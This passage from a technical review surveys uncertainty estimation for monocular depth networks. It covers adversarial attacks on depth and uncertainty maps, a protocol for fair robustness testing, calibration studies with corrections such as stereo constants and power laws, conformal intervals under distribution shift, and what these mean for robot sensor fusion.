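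Evidential uncertainty grew more than any other here, the opposite of what Nair and colleagues and Baumann and colleagues found. Its error also grew the most, however, and relative to that growth its uncertainty did about as well as dropout's. Its size ratio under attack was 1.1, so the uncertainty was about right on average, but its negative log-likelihood of 13.31 was by far the worst. If the network had given every pixel the same average variance, a Gaussian negative log-likelihood would have been about −0.6. The much higher value suggests that some badly wrong pixels had very small uncertainties.

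Bui and Liu report the ensemble's total uncertainty, which includes predicted noise, while Baumann and colleagues, whose ensemble responded strongly, plotted the epistemic part. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. If only 4% of the ensemble's variance on clean images was epistemic, that part could have almost doubled while the total uncertainty rose by 2%. A system that monitors only the total could therefore miss a clear increase in disagreement between the networks.

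### Stronger attacks on the depth map

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and takes one large step, even though that gradient is reliable only for small changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step changes any value by more than ε from the original, PGD brings that value back within the limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as significantly more effective than FGSM, particularly against models with defences. A network that resists FGSM may therefore fail under PGD at the same ε.

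The effect of an attack also depends on which loss the attacker increases. The training loss of a Gaussian network rises steeply as the predicted uncertainty falls below the error, so an attack on this loss tends to lower the uncertainty wherever the error already exceeds it. An attack on the squared depth error does not target the uncertainty, which may rise or fall. Two papers that both report "FGSM with ε = 0.02" can therefore describe quite different tests.

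It is encouraging if uncertainty rises under an attack on depth alone, but the attacker in that case is not trying to keep it low. An attacker who does try can adjust tens of thousands of values in an image. Some small change will increase the depth error without changing the average uncertainty, unless the changes that raise the error are exactly the ones that raise the average uncertainty. The attacker may have to accept a smaller depth error, and only an experiment can show how much smaller.

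### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Researchers have studied attacks on uncertainty mostly in image classification. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), Galil and El-Yaniv damaged classifiers' confidence estimates without changing any predicted label. They suggest that a similar attack on regression would try to reverse the order of the uncertainties. If it succeeded, a depth network would assign higher uncertainty to accurate pixels than to inaccurate ones, and an operator who checked only the depth map would see nothing wrong.

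Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make a classifier accept unfamiliar images that it would otherwise have rejected as too uncertain. All four uncertainty methods they tested became overconfident under attack. They did not test depth estimation.

The size of the effect varied greatly. One classifier, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, rejected 90% of unfamiliar house-number images before the attack and 2% after it. Another method's rejection rate fell from 95% to 81% on the house numbers but from 69% to 1% on unfamiliar letters, so robustness on one dataset was a poor guide to robustness on another. Rejection rates fell less for ensembles than for most methods, but Zeng and colleagues attacked ensembles with a single step and the other methods with ten, so the comparison favours ensembles. Ensembles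 trained on attacked images rejected more unfamiliar images than ordinary ensembles did, both before and after the attack, though the attack still reduced the number they rejected.

Per-pixel tasks are vulnerable in principle as well. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes attacks that lower the stated uncertainty from attacks that raise it, and extends the approach to semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. Raising the uncertainty can also do harm, for example by causing unnecessary stops in a robot that halts whenever its depth map is uncertain.

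*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) is the work mathematically closest to depth estimation. It covers attacks on regression models as well as classifiers, and the attacker can target the whole predicted distribution instead of only its mean. For example, an attack on a depth model could aim to make it predict 8 metres, with an uncertainty of 10 centimetres, for a wall 3 metres away. The experiments used linear models and a Bayesian neural network on much smaller problems than depth maps. Arce and colleagues note that some earlier studies suggested Bayesian models might naturally resist attacks, but that later findings show no such guarantee.

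It is unclear how far these results apply to ensembles and dropout in depth networks. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) observes that nearly all earlier attacks on uncertainty targeted aleatoric estimates from a single deterministic model. To fool an ensemble, an attacker must make all its members wrong in the same way, because any disagreement raises the epistemic uncertainty. That is probably harder than fooling one network, although the members may share weaknesses.

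### Chosen objects, printed patches and projected light

Security researchers have tested depth networks against attacks with more specific goals than a large average error. *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (2020) covers three kinds of attack. One makes the whole depth map as wrong as possible, as FGSM does. A targeted attack changes the predicted depth of one chosen object to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the map unchanged. A universal attack uses a single pattern that works on many images, instead of a new one computed for each.

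As with a small unfamiliar object, an average over the whole image could easily miss the targeted attack.

An attacker who cannot alter the image file can alter the scene instead. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) tested patterned patches, both pasted into images and printed and placed in real scenes. One network predicted roughly the attacker's chosen depth at the patch. A second, more complex network was less affected but still made significant errors. *SAAM* (2023) reports a patch that caused a depth error of 60% and affected 99% of the target region. Because these patches are visible, the attack is specified by their size, position and appearance instead of ε.

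In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues projected light patterns onto objects and made parts of the objects disappear from the depth map. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) considers damage to the camera lens as an attack. A scratch can also come from ordinary wear, and the photograph doesn't show whether it was deliberate.

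All the effects above are errors in depth. They show what an uncertainty map would need to detect, but not whether it would succeed.

Adversarial images remain a problem for depth foundation models. Many of these models build on a general-purpose image encoder such as DINOv2, according to a survey by Liu and colleagues, and recent work on defences attacks depth predictions made from DINOv2 features. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses ten-step PGD with ε of about 0.03 on 648 indoor images from NYU Depth v2. Its defence combines several sets of features before the network predicts depth. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces the number of colour levels in the image and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, which may disrupt the adversarial pattern. It scores depth by RMSE, so a better score would not show whether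 the uncertainty estimates had improved.

*Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found that masking out the pixels that matter least for predicting depth protected a network against an iterative version of FGSM. Much of the attack's effect evidently came through parts of the image that the network did not need. This defence uses a second network to choose which pixels to mask, and that network needs adversarial training of its own.

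### How to run a fair test

A test of uncertainty under attack should include the following steps.

1. **Report error and uncertainty together at every strength, including zero.** Separate curves that both slope upwards can hide a growing gap. Give the size ratio at each ε, because an uncertainty that rises by 20% while the error doubles is falling behind.
2. **Add random noise of the same size.** Move every value up or down by ε at random. Suppose that random noise leaves the average error at 0.3 metres and raises the average uncertainty from 0.3 to 0.5 metres, and that the attack also raises the uncertainty to 0.5 metres but the error to 1.2 metres. The uncertainty then responds to graininess in the image and not to the wrong depths. An AUROC between attacked images and randomly altered ones measures this directly.
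3. **Use iterative attacks as well as FGSM.** Increase the number of steps until the error stops rising, and start from several random points within the allowed range. If more steps produce a smaller error, the attack itself is probably faulty.
4. **Attack the uncertainty method too.** Give the attacker full knowledge of how the system computes its uncertainty. For an ensemble, the gradient has to pass through every member, and for dropout it has to be an average over many samples. One attack should seek large errors with low uncertainty, and another should seek high uncertainty on accurate depth maps. Plot the largest error the attacker achieves at each level of uncertainty.
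5. **Check that uncertainty rises where the error is.** Compute AUSE within each attacked image, along with AURG as a share of the possible gain. Score the target region separately when the attack affects a single object.
6. **Compare methods at equal error as well as equal ε.** The same ε produced very different errors in Bui and Liu's six networks. A network whose error triples has more reason to raise its uncertainty than one whose error grows by half.
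7. **State the loss, the scale of the pixel values and the training labels.** Without these, nobody can tell whether two results disagree or come from different tests.

A ten-step attack on an ensemble of five networks takes 50 forward and backward passes for each image and starting point. When computing time is short, testing fewer images is better than weakening the attack, because a weak attack makes every method look safer, while a smaller sample only makes the averages less precise.

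Passing all these tests doesn't prove that an uncertainty method is secure, because a better attack may exist. If the method includes a step that blocks the gradient, such as rounding, an attack that relies on the gradient can fail for that reason alone. Zeng and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by rewriting random sampling in a form that lets the gradient through.

### Separate scores for attacks and natural shift

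If the test images are representative, a method's score on foggy or foreign streets indicates its average performance there and roughly how often it will fail. A score on adversarial images cannot be read this way, because it depends on how much effort, knowledge and freedom the attacker had, and real attackers will not copy the researcher's settings.

The same uncertainty estimate can also respond well to unfamiliar images and poorly to adversarial ones. In Bui and Liu's experiment, the ensemble's uncertainty more than tripled on images of unfamiliar streets but rose by only 2% on attacked images of rooms. A threshold between the values for rooms and streets would have flagged most of the street images and accepted nearly all the attacked room images, although the attack had doubled the error. Some of the difference is explained by the much larger errors on the street images, but the street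 result alone would still not have shown how little the uncertainty rose under attack.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) scores image classifiers separately on clean, naturally corrupted and attacked images. One adversarially trained classifier labelled 85% of clean images correctly, 76% of corrupted ones and 55% of attacked ones. The paper also measures how well uncertainty separates wrong labels from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 on clean images, 0.85 on corrupted ones and 0.78 on attacked ones. Natural corruption barely affected the uncertainty's usefulness, while the attack clearly reduced it. Averaging the three AUROCs would give 0.83 and hide this difference.

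Improving one score can also leave the other unchanged or make it worse. An attacker can still search for a pattern that a network trained on fog has never learned to handle. Adversarial training covers only the attacks the researcher included. Patches and scratched lenses also need their own entries, because they are neither faint changes to every pixel nor ordinary weather.

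## Whether the stated uncertainty is as large as the error, and how to correct it

A robot that keeps a safety margin needs uncertainties of the right size, yet most published comparisons would give the same results if every uncertainty were halved. In a recent study, Landgraf and colleagues tested how well five methods find errors in a foundation model's depth maps. Two other recent studies, Kim and Huang's *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* and one by Deng and colleagues, measured the size of the uncertainty directly. Both found it wrong in nearly every case and tested corrections.

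### Finding errors with Depth Anything V2

Landgraf and colleagues fine-tuned Depth Anything V2 to predict depth in metres on four datasets: rooms from NYU Depth v2, streets from Cityscapes, aerial images from UseGeo and household objects from HOPE. Only HOPE has a built-in shift between training and test data, because its 49,450 training images are computer-generated and its 457 test images are real. They ruled out full ensembles because training each member from random weights would discard what the foundation model had learned.

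The table gives results for the smallest encoder. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of inaccurate pixels that fell in the more uncertain half of their image, which would be 50% for a random uncertainty map. The last two show Spearman's correlation between uncertainty and error in metres.

| Images | Errors found, Gaussian head | Errors found, best other method | Correlation, Gaussian head | Correlation, best other method |
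|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 85% | 70% (sub-ensemble) | 0.37 | 0.37 (dropout) |
| Streets | 71% | 65% (sub-ensemble) | 0.72 | 0.67 (sub-ensemble) |
| Household objects | 58% | 56% (flips) | 0.39 | 0.25 (flips) |
| Aerial images | 24% | 67% (dropout) | 0.09 | 0.06 (learned confidence) |

The Gaussian head did best on the first three datasets and is one of the two methods that need the least compute. But its lead on street images depends on the encoder and the score. With the two larger encoders, it still found the most errors, but the sub-ensemble had a higher correlation (0.73 against 0.61 with the middle encoder) and a slightly lower AUSE.

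PAvPU is the share of pixels that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. Its maximum depends on the depth maps, so comparing raw scores can be misleading. With the smallest encoder, on images of rooms, dropout scored 0.533 and the Gaussian head 0.529, but dropout's less accurate depth maps gave it a higher maximum (0.633, compared with 0.576). Measured from the 0.5 of a random uncertainty map, dropout achieved 25% of the possible gain and the Gaussian head 38%.

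The street and household scores are harder to interpret. With a median threshold, PAvPU must equal 0.5 plus p(accurate | certain) minus the share of accurate pixels. The room results fit this formula to within rounding. For the Gaussian head on streets, the formula gives 0.52, but the published PAvPU is 0.695. The scores would be consistent if 50% of the pixels were accurate, instead of the published 67%. One possible cause of the mismatch is that the scoring code counted pixels without a measured depth as inaccurate. The Gaussian head achieved between 39% and 59% of the possible gain, depending on which share is right. The order of the methods is probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

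On aerial images, no method worked well. PAvPU stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 for every method and encoder, and the correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.13. Dropout found 67% of the inaccurate pixels, but these made up only about 2% of the image.

Landgraf and colleagues attribute the Gaussian head's failure there to the large distances, which inflate its loss. This can be only part of the explanation. Large distances can make training harder, but they do not change which uncertainty map is best, because multiplying all depths and uncertainties by the same factor only adds a constant to the loss. The choice of error measure may also have contributed. The Gaussian head predicts uncertainty in metres, whereas a pixel counts as inaccurate if its relative error is large, and the head's uncertainty did have a slight positive correlation with errors in metres.

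None of these scores shows whether the Gaussian head's variances were the right size. Neither does the calibration error that Hornauer and colleagues use for their gradient score, despite its name. To compare methods whose outputs have different units, they first rescale all the errors to run from 0 to 1 and do the same with the uncertainties, so halving every uncertainty has no effect on the calibration error.

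### Size ratios on KITTI

Kim and Huang divided the error at each pixel by the stated uncertainty, for 17 uncertainty estimates on KITTI. The estimates came from MonoProb, the methods of Poggi and colleagues, several other self-supervised networks and three systems trained with measured depths. The ratios here are the median version, r_med, unless noted otherwise, and r_med equals 1 for a correct Gaussian.

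The ratio of error to stated uncertainty should be 1, but it ranged from 0.6 to 6 and was wrong for every estimate. MonoProb's errors were 1.94 times its stated uncertainty, although its designers meant that uncertainty to be a standard deviation in metres. One version of OKVIS2-X, a mapping system whose depth network learned from measured depths, overstated its uncertainty, with a ratio of 0.66.

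For self-supervised networks, the cause of the mismatch between uncertainty and error is fairly clear. They learn by reconstructing images, and no term in their loss compares the stated uncertainty with the depth error, so nothing in training makes the two similar in size.

The ratios would probably be worse for a robot that needs distances in metres. Before scoring, Kim and Huang multiplied each depth map and its uncertainty by the factor that matched the map's median depth to the lidar's. This standard step removes any error in scale from the test.

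### One constant from stereo pairs

The simplest correction multiplies every uncertainty by one number. An engineer with measured depths can choose the number that brings the ratio to 1, but self-supervised networks are attractive mainly where no such measurements exist. Kim and Huang estimate the number from pairs of photographs taken side by side:

1. For each of 326 validation images, compute a second depth map by semi-global matching, an older technique that finds the same surface in both photographs and triangulates its distance.
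2. Rescale this map so that its overall scale matches the network's.
3. At each pixel, divide the difference between the two depths by the network's uncertainty.
4. Take the median of these ratios over all pixels and divide it by 0.6745. Multiply every uncertainty by the result.

Stereo matching can be wrong at individual pixels, as long as the typical difference between stereo and network is as large as the network's typical error. This was nearly true on KITTI, where the stereo constant was within 8% of the one fitted to lidar for 16 of the 17 estimates. Once the constant is known, the system needs only one camera.

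The table shows the effect on MonoProb, measured on 326 other images. The last two columns give the calibration error across 20 bins, where 0 is best. The bins are sorted by uncertainty in the first of these columns and by true depth in the second.

| Version | r_med | r_rms | Error across uncertainty levels | Error across depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.94 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 0.19 |
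| Constant from lidar | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Constant from stereo | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Retrained, then constant from stereo | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The stereo constant gave a ratio closer to 1 than the lidar constant did, but only by luck. The lidar constant was exactly right for the validation images, where MonoProb's ratio was 2.15. The test images are the other half of the same dataset, filmed in the same city, but their ratio was 1.94, about 10% lower, so the lidar constant was slightly too large for them.

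The two ratios also disagree. By r_rms, which gives more weight to the largest errors, the corrected uncertainties are about 20% too large. If the errors are not Gaussian, no constant can make both ratios equal 1, so an engineer has to decide which one matters for the system.

### What a constant cannot fix

When MonoProb's uncertainty rises tenfold, its error rises only 5.5-fold. The uncertainty therefore exaggerates the differences in error between pixels, and it understates the error by the largest factor at the pixels with the lowest uncertainty. Multiplying every uncertainty by 2 does not change this pattern.

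A single constant also cannot correct the uncertainty at every distance. In the nearest range, MonoProb's errors were more than three times its uncertainty, so multiplying the uncertainty by about 2 still leaves the errors more than 1.5 times as large. A larger constant would fix the near range but make the uncertainty too large at middle distances.

Using a separate constant for each level of uncertainty removed most of the error across uncertainty levels, reducing it to 0.06, but reduced the error across depths only from 0.19 to 0.14. Using a separate constant for each combination of uncertainty and depth reduced the error across depths further, to 0.09.

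Kim and Huang got better results by retraining the uncertainty. They train a new copy of the network to reproduce MonoProb's depth maps, as in self-teaching, and add a second loss for the uncertainty alone:

L = (d − d₂)² / (2σ²) + log σ

Here d is the depth the network predicts and d₂ is the depth from MonoViT, a self-supervised network with a different design. The loss has the usual Gaussian form, with MonoViT's prediction in place of a measured depth. The training software blocks the gradient of this loss from reaching d, so MonoViT influences the uncertainty but not the depth. The network learns to give a high σ where its depth tends to differ from MonoViT's. Training took 3.7 hours on one graphics card, and MonoViT is not needed afterwards.

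Disagreement between the two networks shows where errors are likely but not how large they are. Their predictions were closer to each other than to the lidar measurements, so before the stereo constant was applied, the retrained uncertainty was even further from the right size than MonoProb's. After the correction, the ratio in the nearest range was 0.96, and a tenfold rise in uncertainty corresponded to a ninefold rise in error. AUSE also improved from 0.034 to 0.025, which scaling by a constant could not have done. But where both networks make the same mistake, training with this loss still produces a low uncertainty.

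The gain was smaller on other networks. Retraining roughly halved both calibration errors on Monodepth2 and Lite-Mono, a lightweight network. On MonoViT, whose errors were already small, it reduced only the calibration error measured across uncertainty levels. Retraining also made the ranking of pixels by uncertainty slightly worse on all three networks, raising AUSE by 2 to 9%.

A constant measured on one dataset works less well on another. NuScenes, also a driving dataset, has no stereo pairs, so Kim and Huang reused the constant from KITTI. With that correction, MonoProb's ratio on NuScenes was 1.4, so an engineer who trusted the KITTI constant would have underestimated the errors by nearly a third. Since the constant was about 2, the uncorrected ratio must have been about 2.8. On Argoverse and DrivingStereo, which have stereo pairs, a newly measured constant matched the lidar constant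 less closely than on KITTI. Errors in stereo matching are probably the cause, since there are three times as many on DrivingStereo as on KITTI. All four datasets are of roads, so the experiments don't show how far off the constant would be in a building or in fog.

### Confidence in models that reconstruct a scene

Deng and colleagues tested seven models that take several images of a scene and predict a three-dimensional point for every pixel. This is easier than predicting depth from one image, because the views constrain each other. The results are still relevant here because the models learn their confidence with the same kind of loss as the learned confidence weights in the comparison by Landgraf and colleagues. With that loss, α/C should equal the average error at pixels with confidence C. Deng and colleagues use α/C as the stated uncertainty, so the mean of error divided by uncertainty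 should be 1.

The evaluation covered eight-frame clips from 13 datasets, about 28 billion scored pixels in all. The models' confidence ranked pixels within an image fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.43. But the size of the stated uncertainty was wrong by a factor of 2.4 in the median combination of model, dataset and output, and it was nearly always too small.

The gap was largest where the models were most confident. For DUSt3R, the earliest of the seven, the ratio rose from 1.3 at the least confident pixels to 3.2 at the most confident, and for its successor MASt3R it rose from 2.1 to 15. Many reconstruction programs keep only the pixels above a confidence threshold. Those pixels tend to have smaller errors than the rest, but the models understate their uncertainty the most.

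Five of the models were trained on true three-dimensional data. Their 90% intervals typically covered the true depth at only 29% to 71% of pixels, depending on the model.

Deng and colleagues also tested two models that predict depth from a single image. For Marigold, a diffusion model, they used the spread of ten samples as the uncertainty. This was too small, and the 90% intervals covered only 17 to 41% of the pixels, depending on the dataset. That may be because all ten samples come from the same weights and can share the same mistakes. UniDepth v2 learns to predict its own error, and its predictions were 3 to 34 times the actual error. A robot using Marigold's uncertainties would pass too close to walls, while one using UniDepth's might stop at a doorway it could fit through. Doubling every stated uncertainty to be safe would help with Marigold but make UniDepth's overestimates worse.

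### Why more training does not help

A model might be overconfident simply because its training stopped too early. Deng and colleagues tested this by training DUSt3R further, with its original loss, on CO3Dv2, a collection of videos of everyday objects. At the start, its errors were 2.79 times the stated uncertainty. After about 300 updates the ratio was 1.10, and it stayed between 0.91 and 1.12 for the rest of the run.

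The loss therefore works as intended, and quickly, on the images used for training. In a second experiment, a new confidence output was trained on top of a frozen DUSt3R. Its stated uncertainty was the right size on the training frames but too small on held-out frames. The network makes smaller errors on images it has learned from, and the confidence reflects those smaller errors. A Gaussian head should have the same weakness, because its variance is also learned from errors on training images.

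Overconfidence also has causes other than unfamiliar images. StreamVGGT learned to reproduce another model's output. Its uncertainty was close to the right size when measured against that model, with 90% intervals that covered 90% of the pixels, but its errors against the true geometry were 2.2 times the stated uncertainty. A network trained by self-teaching could fail in the same way. For MASt3R, more than half of the overconfidence on one indoor dataset came from how scale was handled. At its most confident pixels, the errors were 1.1 to 2.1 times the stated uncertainty when each prediction was first rescaled to a standard size, and 2.5 to 5.9 times when errors in overall size counted.

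The experiment suggests that a few hundred extra updates on labelled images from the place where the system will work may be enough to correct the uncertainty estimates. Deng and colleagues tried this only with datasets that were already in DUSt3R's original training data, so it is unproven for a new kind of scene.

### A correction with two constants

Since the most confident pixels need the largest correction, Deng and colleagues replace the single constant with a power law:

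σ′ = eᶜ · σᵇ

The constant c sets the overall size, and b sets how fast the corrected uncertainty grows with the original one. When b = 1, the correction multiplies every uncertainty by the same constant. In the median combination, b was 0.65. If eᶜ is 1.5 and b is 0.7, an uncertainty of 0.01 grows sixfold to 0.06, while one of 0.10 grows threefold to 0.30. The order of the pixels stays the same as long as b is positive. Separate constants for each confidence level corrected the size equally well, but they jump at the boundaries between levels, which can swap the order of pixels with similar uncertainties.

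They fitted each correction on half of the scenes in a dataset and tested it on the other half. The table gives medians over the 168 combinations. The last column shows the share of held-out scenes in which the intervals' coverage was within five percentage points of the stated level.

| Correction | Factor by which the size is off | Ratio, least confident pixels | Ratio, most confident pixels | Scenes with the promised coverage |
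|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | 1.48 | 3.60 | 0% |
| One constant per dataset | 1.14 | 0.59 | 1.47 | 26% |
| Power law | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 33% |
| One constant per scene, fitted to that scene's true geometry | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.42 | 87% |

The power law corrects the interval widths at both ends of the confidence range, and 90% intervals then cover 90.5% of a whole dataset. But coverage is close to 90% in only a third of the individual scenes, because the same confidence goes with different errors in different scenes. Suppose a model gives the same confidence in two rooms, but its errors are typically 5 centimetres in one and 15 in the other. Any formula that uses only the confidence must give both rooms the same interval widths. Intervals wide enough for 90% coverage over both rooms together will cover nearly everything in the first room and too little in the second.

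The last row of the table confirms this. A constant fitted to each scene raises the share to 87%, but fitting it requires the scene's true geometry, and a system that had that geometry would not need the model. The constant still leaves some scenes out because scenes also differ in how their errors are distributed, for example in how many very large errors they have.

Deng and colleagues tried to predict a scene's error level from the model's output, without success. They tested four published methods that give more weight to calibration frames that resemble the new frame in how many pixels fall at each confidence level. None raised the share of scenes with the promised coverage. Evidently two frames can be similar in this respect and still have very different errors.

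The constants transfer to new datasets better than one might expect. When each model's two constants were taken from the other 12 datasets, the stated uncertainty was off by a factor of 1.35 in the median combination, compared with 2.41 without correction. Refitting the constants on a few labelled scenes from the new dataset reduced the factor to between 1.06 and 1.18, depending on the model. Refitting is worth the effort for an engineer who can measure the true depth in even a few places.

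### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction sets interval widths directly from observed errors and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Its simplest form, split conformal prediction, works as follows.

1. Set aside calibration cases with measured depths that played no part in training.
2. For each case, divide the absolute error by the stated uncertainty.
3. Sort the ratios. With n cases and a target of 90%, take the ratio at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
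4. For a new prediction d with uncertainty σ, give the interval d ± qσ.

With 99 calibration cases, q is the 90th smallest ratio. If q is 3.1, a pixel with an uncertainty of 0.2 metres gets an interval that extends 0.62 metres to each side of its predicted depth.

New cases are guaranteed to fall inside their intervals at least 90% of the time on average, even if the errors aren't Gaussian and the network is poor. *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026) explains, for depth maps from a camera that photographs projected stripes, that the uncertainty doesn't need a unit either. The ratio q converts any positive score into metres, including a learned confidence or a gradient score. A poor score still gives 90% coverage, but its intervals will be too wide at some pixels and too narrow at others.

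The guarantee rests on one assumption, that calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. This is already doubtful for pixels because errors within an image are correlated. A calibration set of 50 room photographs with 15 million pixels is therefore closer to 50 independent cases than to 15 million.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note that no method can guarantee the correct coverage for each kind of input separately. In the work of Deng and colleagues, for example, coverage was 90% over a dataset but wrong in most of its scenes. For a robot, coverage near obstacles matters much more than coverage of the far wall, and the average doesn't distinguish the two.

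### Intervals under shift

Unfamiliar images break exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer applies. Bui and Liu's Gaussian network, trained on rooms, had an r_rms of 1.1 on rooms and 4.2 on streets. If the errors were Gaussian on both, intervals with 90% coverage on rooms would cover only about 33% of the street pixels, and the drop could not be detected from the intervals alone.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows such a failure on images of tissue samples. Coverage matched the promised level on test images from the same source as the calibration images, but fell short on images from a different source. According to the paper, a change in how often each answer occurs is enough to break the guarantee, even if the images otherwise look the same. The equivalent for depth would be a robot moving from small offices to long corridors.

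One remedy is to weight the calibration cases by how common similar images are in the new setting. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that the relation between input and answer must stay the same when the mix of inputs changes, and that someone has to estimate how much more or less common each input has become. Weighting could help a system calibrated in offices and corridors if the proportions of the two changed. It cannot help a system calibrated on rooms and taken outside, because there are no calibration images resembling a street to give more weight to. Where the shift cannot be specified, there is still a theoretical limit on how much coverage can be lost, but it depends on how far apart the two distributions are, which is usually unknown.

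Another remedy computes a new threshold for every test case to provide coverage for a family of shifts, which the engineer must specify in advance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found that this took 1.5 seconds per test case with 300 calibration cases and 30 seconds with 1,000, and that the resulting intervals were much wider than necessary. Even at 1.5 seconds per pixel, computing thresholds separately for the 20,480 pixels of an image in the standard indoor test would take over eight hours.

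The guarantee can survive any shift if the true depth arrives soon after each prediction. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, consider a car with a fast camera and a slower depth sensor. The network predicts an interval for every pixel, the sensor then delivers the true depths, and the software adjusts a width parameter θ for the next frame:

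θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + γ(lₜ − r)

Here lₜ is the share of pixels whose true depth fell outside its interval, r is the share that the user accepts, and γ is a fixed step size. With r = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, a frame with 40% of its pixels outside their intervals raises θ by 0.01, and a frame with none outside lowers it by the same amount. Over a long enough drive, the average of lₜ approaches r. The proof makes no assumption about the images, so the result holds even if an adversary chooses them.

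On 2,000 frames of road video, the method's average coverage was 80.00%, matching its 80% target. But the intervals averaged 18 metres wide, which makes them of little use for deciding whether to brake. In 17% of the frames, at least 40% of the pixels at the centre of the image, where the road ahead usually is, fell outside their intervals. Feldman and colleagues added a second target to keep such frames below 10%. Their share fell to 9.9%, and overall coverage rose to about 86%.

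A guarantee that holds only as a long-run average is weak protection for a moving car. Intervals that contained every possible depth in four frames out of five, and no depths in the fifth, would satisfy it exactly. The guarantee also doesn't limit the errors in the first frames after a sudden change, such as the entrance to a tunnel, when θ still has the value that suited the open road. And if the car's depth sensor fails, the guarantee no longer holds, just when the car depends entirely on the camera.

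## What a benchmark score says about a vision system in use

An engineer choosing an uncertainty method needs a score for the property the system will rely on. A method can be good for cleaning up a depth map but useless for deciding when a driver should take over.

### What each use requires

A system that discards its worst pixels needs uncertainty estimates that rank the pixels correctly. *3D Lidar Reconstruction with Probabilistic Depth Completion for Robotic Navigation* (2022) describes a robot mapping system in which a network uses camera images to fill in the depths between sparse lidar points, and the software rejects the filled-in depths that have high uncertainty. Rejecting them made the reconstructed surfaces and the map of free space more accurate. According to *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, the developers chose the cut-off by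 how well the mapping worked. If every uncertainty had been half as large, they would have chosen half the cut-off and rejected the same pixels. AUSE suits this use, but it averages over every possible share of discarded pixels. A system discards one particular share, so the sparsification curve at that share is more informative.

Using one confidence threshold for every scene also requires the stated uncertainty to match the size of the error. Several scene reconstruction programs keep only the points above a fixed confidence. Deng and colleagues point out that this assumes a given confidence corresponds to the same error in every prediction. For St4RTrack, one of the seven models they tested, errors were 0.98 times the stated uncertainty on scenes it had trained on and 6.05 times on new scenes from the same datasets. A threshold that lets through errors of about 5 centimetres on the training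 scenes could therefore let through errors of about 30 centimetres on new ones. The model still ranked pixels within an image better than chance, so the problem would have been hard to detect from a ranking score. Discarding a fixed share of every image avoids the threshold, but it removes accurate pixels from easy images and keeps inaccurate ones in hard images.

Combining depth estimates with other measurements requires uncertainties of the right size at every range. The mapping system in *OKVIS2-X* (2025) merges depth estimates from two networks according to their predicted uncertainties. One network uses a stereo pair with cameras 11 centimetres apart, so it works even when the robot stands still. The other uses up to eight views taken while the robot moves, which can be up to 50 centimetres apart. *OKVIS2-X* fine-tunes both networks only on synthetic images, so nothing in the training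 ensures that the uncertainties are the right size on real images.

The usual rule for combining depth estimates weights each one by 1/σ², where σ is its stated uncertainty. Suppose a depth network's errors at close range are typically 0.3 metres but its stated uncertainty is 0.1 metres, the same threefold understatement that MonoProb showed in its nearest range. A second sensor has a stated uncertainty of 0.2 metres, which is correct. The network then gets 80% of the weight instead of the correct 31%. The combined depth is typically off by 0.24 metres, which is worse than the second sensor alone, and its stated uncertainty is only 0.09 metres.

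Some systems correct the size of their uncertainty estimates first, and *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* lists several approaches. One system fits a constant on a validation set. MP-SfM fits a constant to a point cloud from a different dataset and adds a minimum uncertainty that grows with depth. Mono-SF trains a small correction network on measured depths. If the network's uncertainty were right at long range, a constant alone would not fix the example above.

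The same requirement applies when the other sensor does not measure depth. *MAC-I²* (2026) combines a camera with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, and predicts uncertainties for both that reflect the actual size of the noise. Relative confidence is enough to weight image features against each other, but weighting the camera against the inertial sensor requires the actual noise size.

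A good size ratio on single images does not guarantee reliable uncertainties in a map built from many frames. *Probabilistic Volumetric Fusion for Dense Monocular SLAM* (2022) averages depth maps from video into one model of the scene, and the standard method it builds on treats every depth measurement as independent. If a network repeats the same 0.3-metre error in 25 frames and correctly gives an uncertainty of 0.3 metres each time, the average is still wrong by 0.3 metres, but its stated uncertainty falls to 0.06 metres. *Volumetric Occupancy Mapping With Probabilistic Depth Completion for Robotic Navigation* (2020) builds a map that shows robots where space is free. In such a map, a wrong depth with too small an uncertainty can mark an obstacle as free space.

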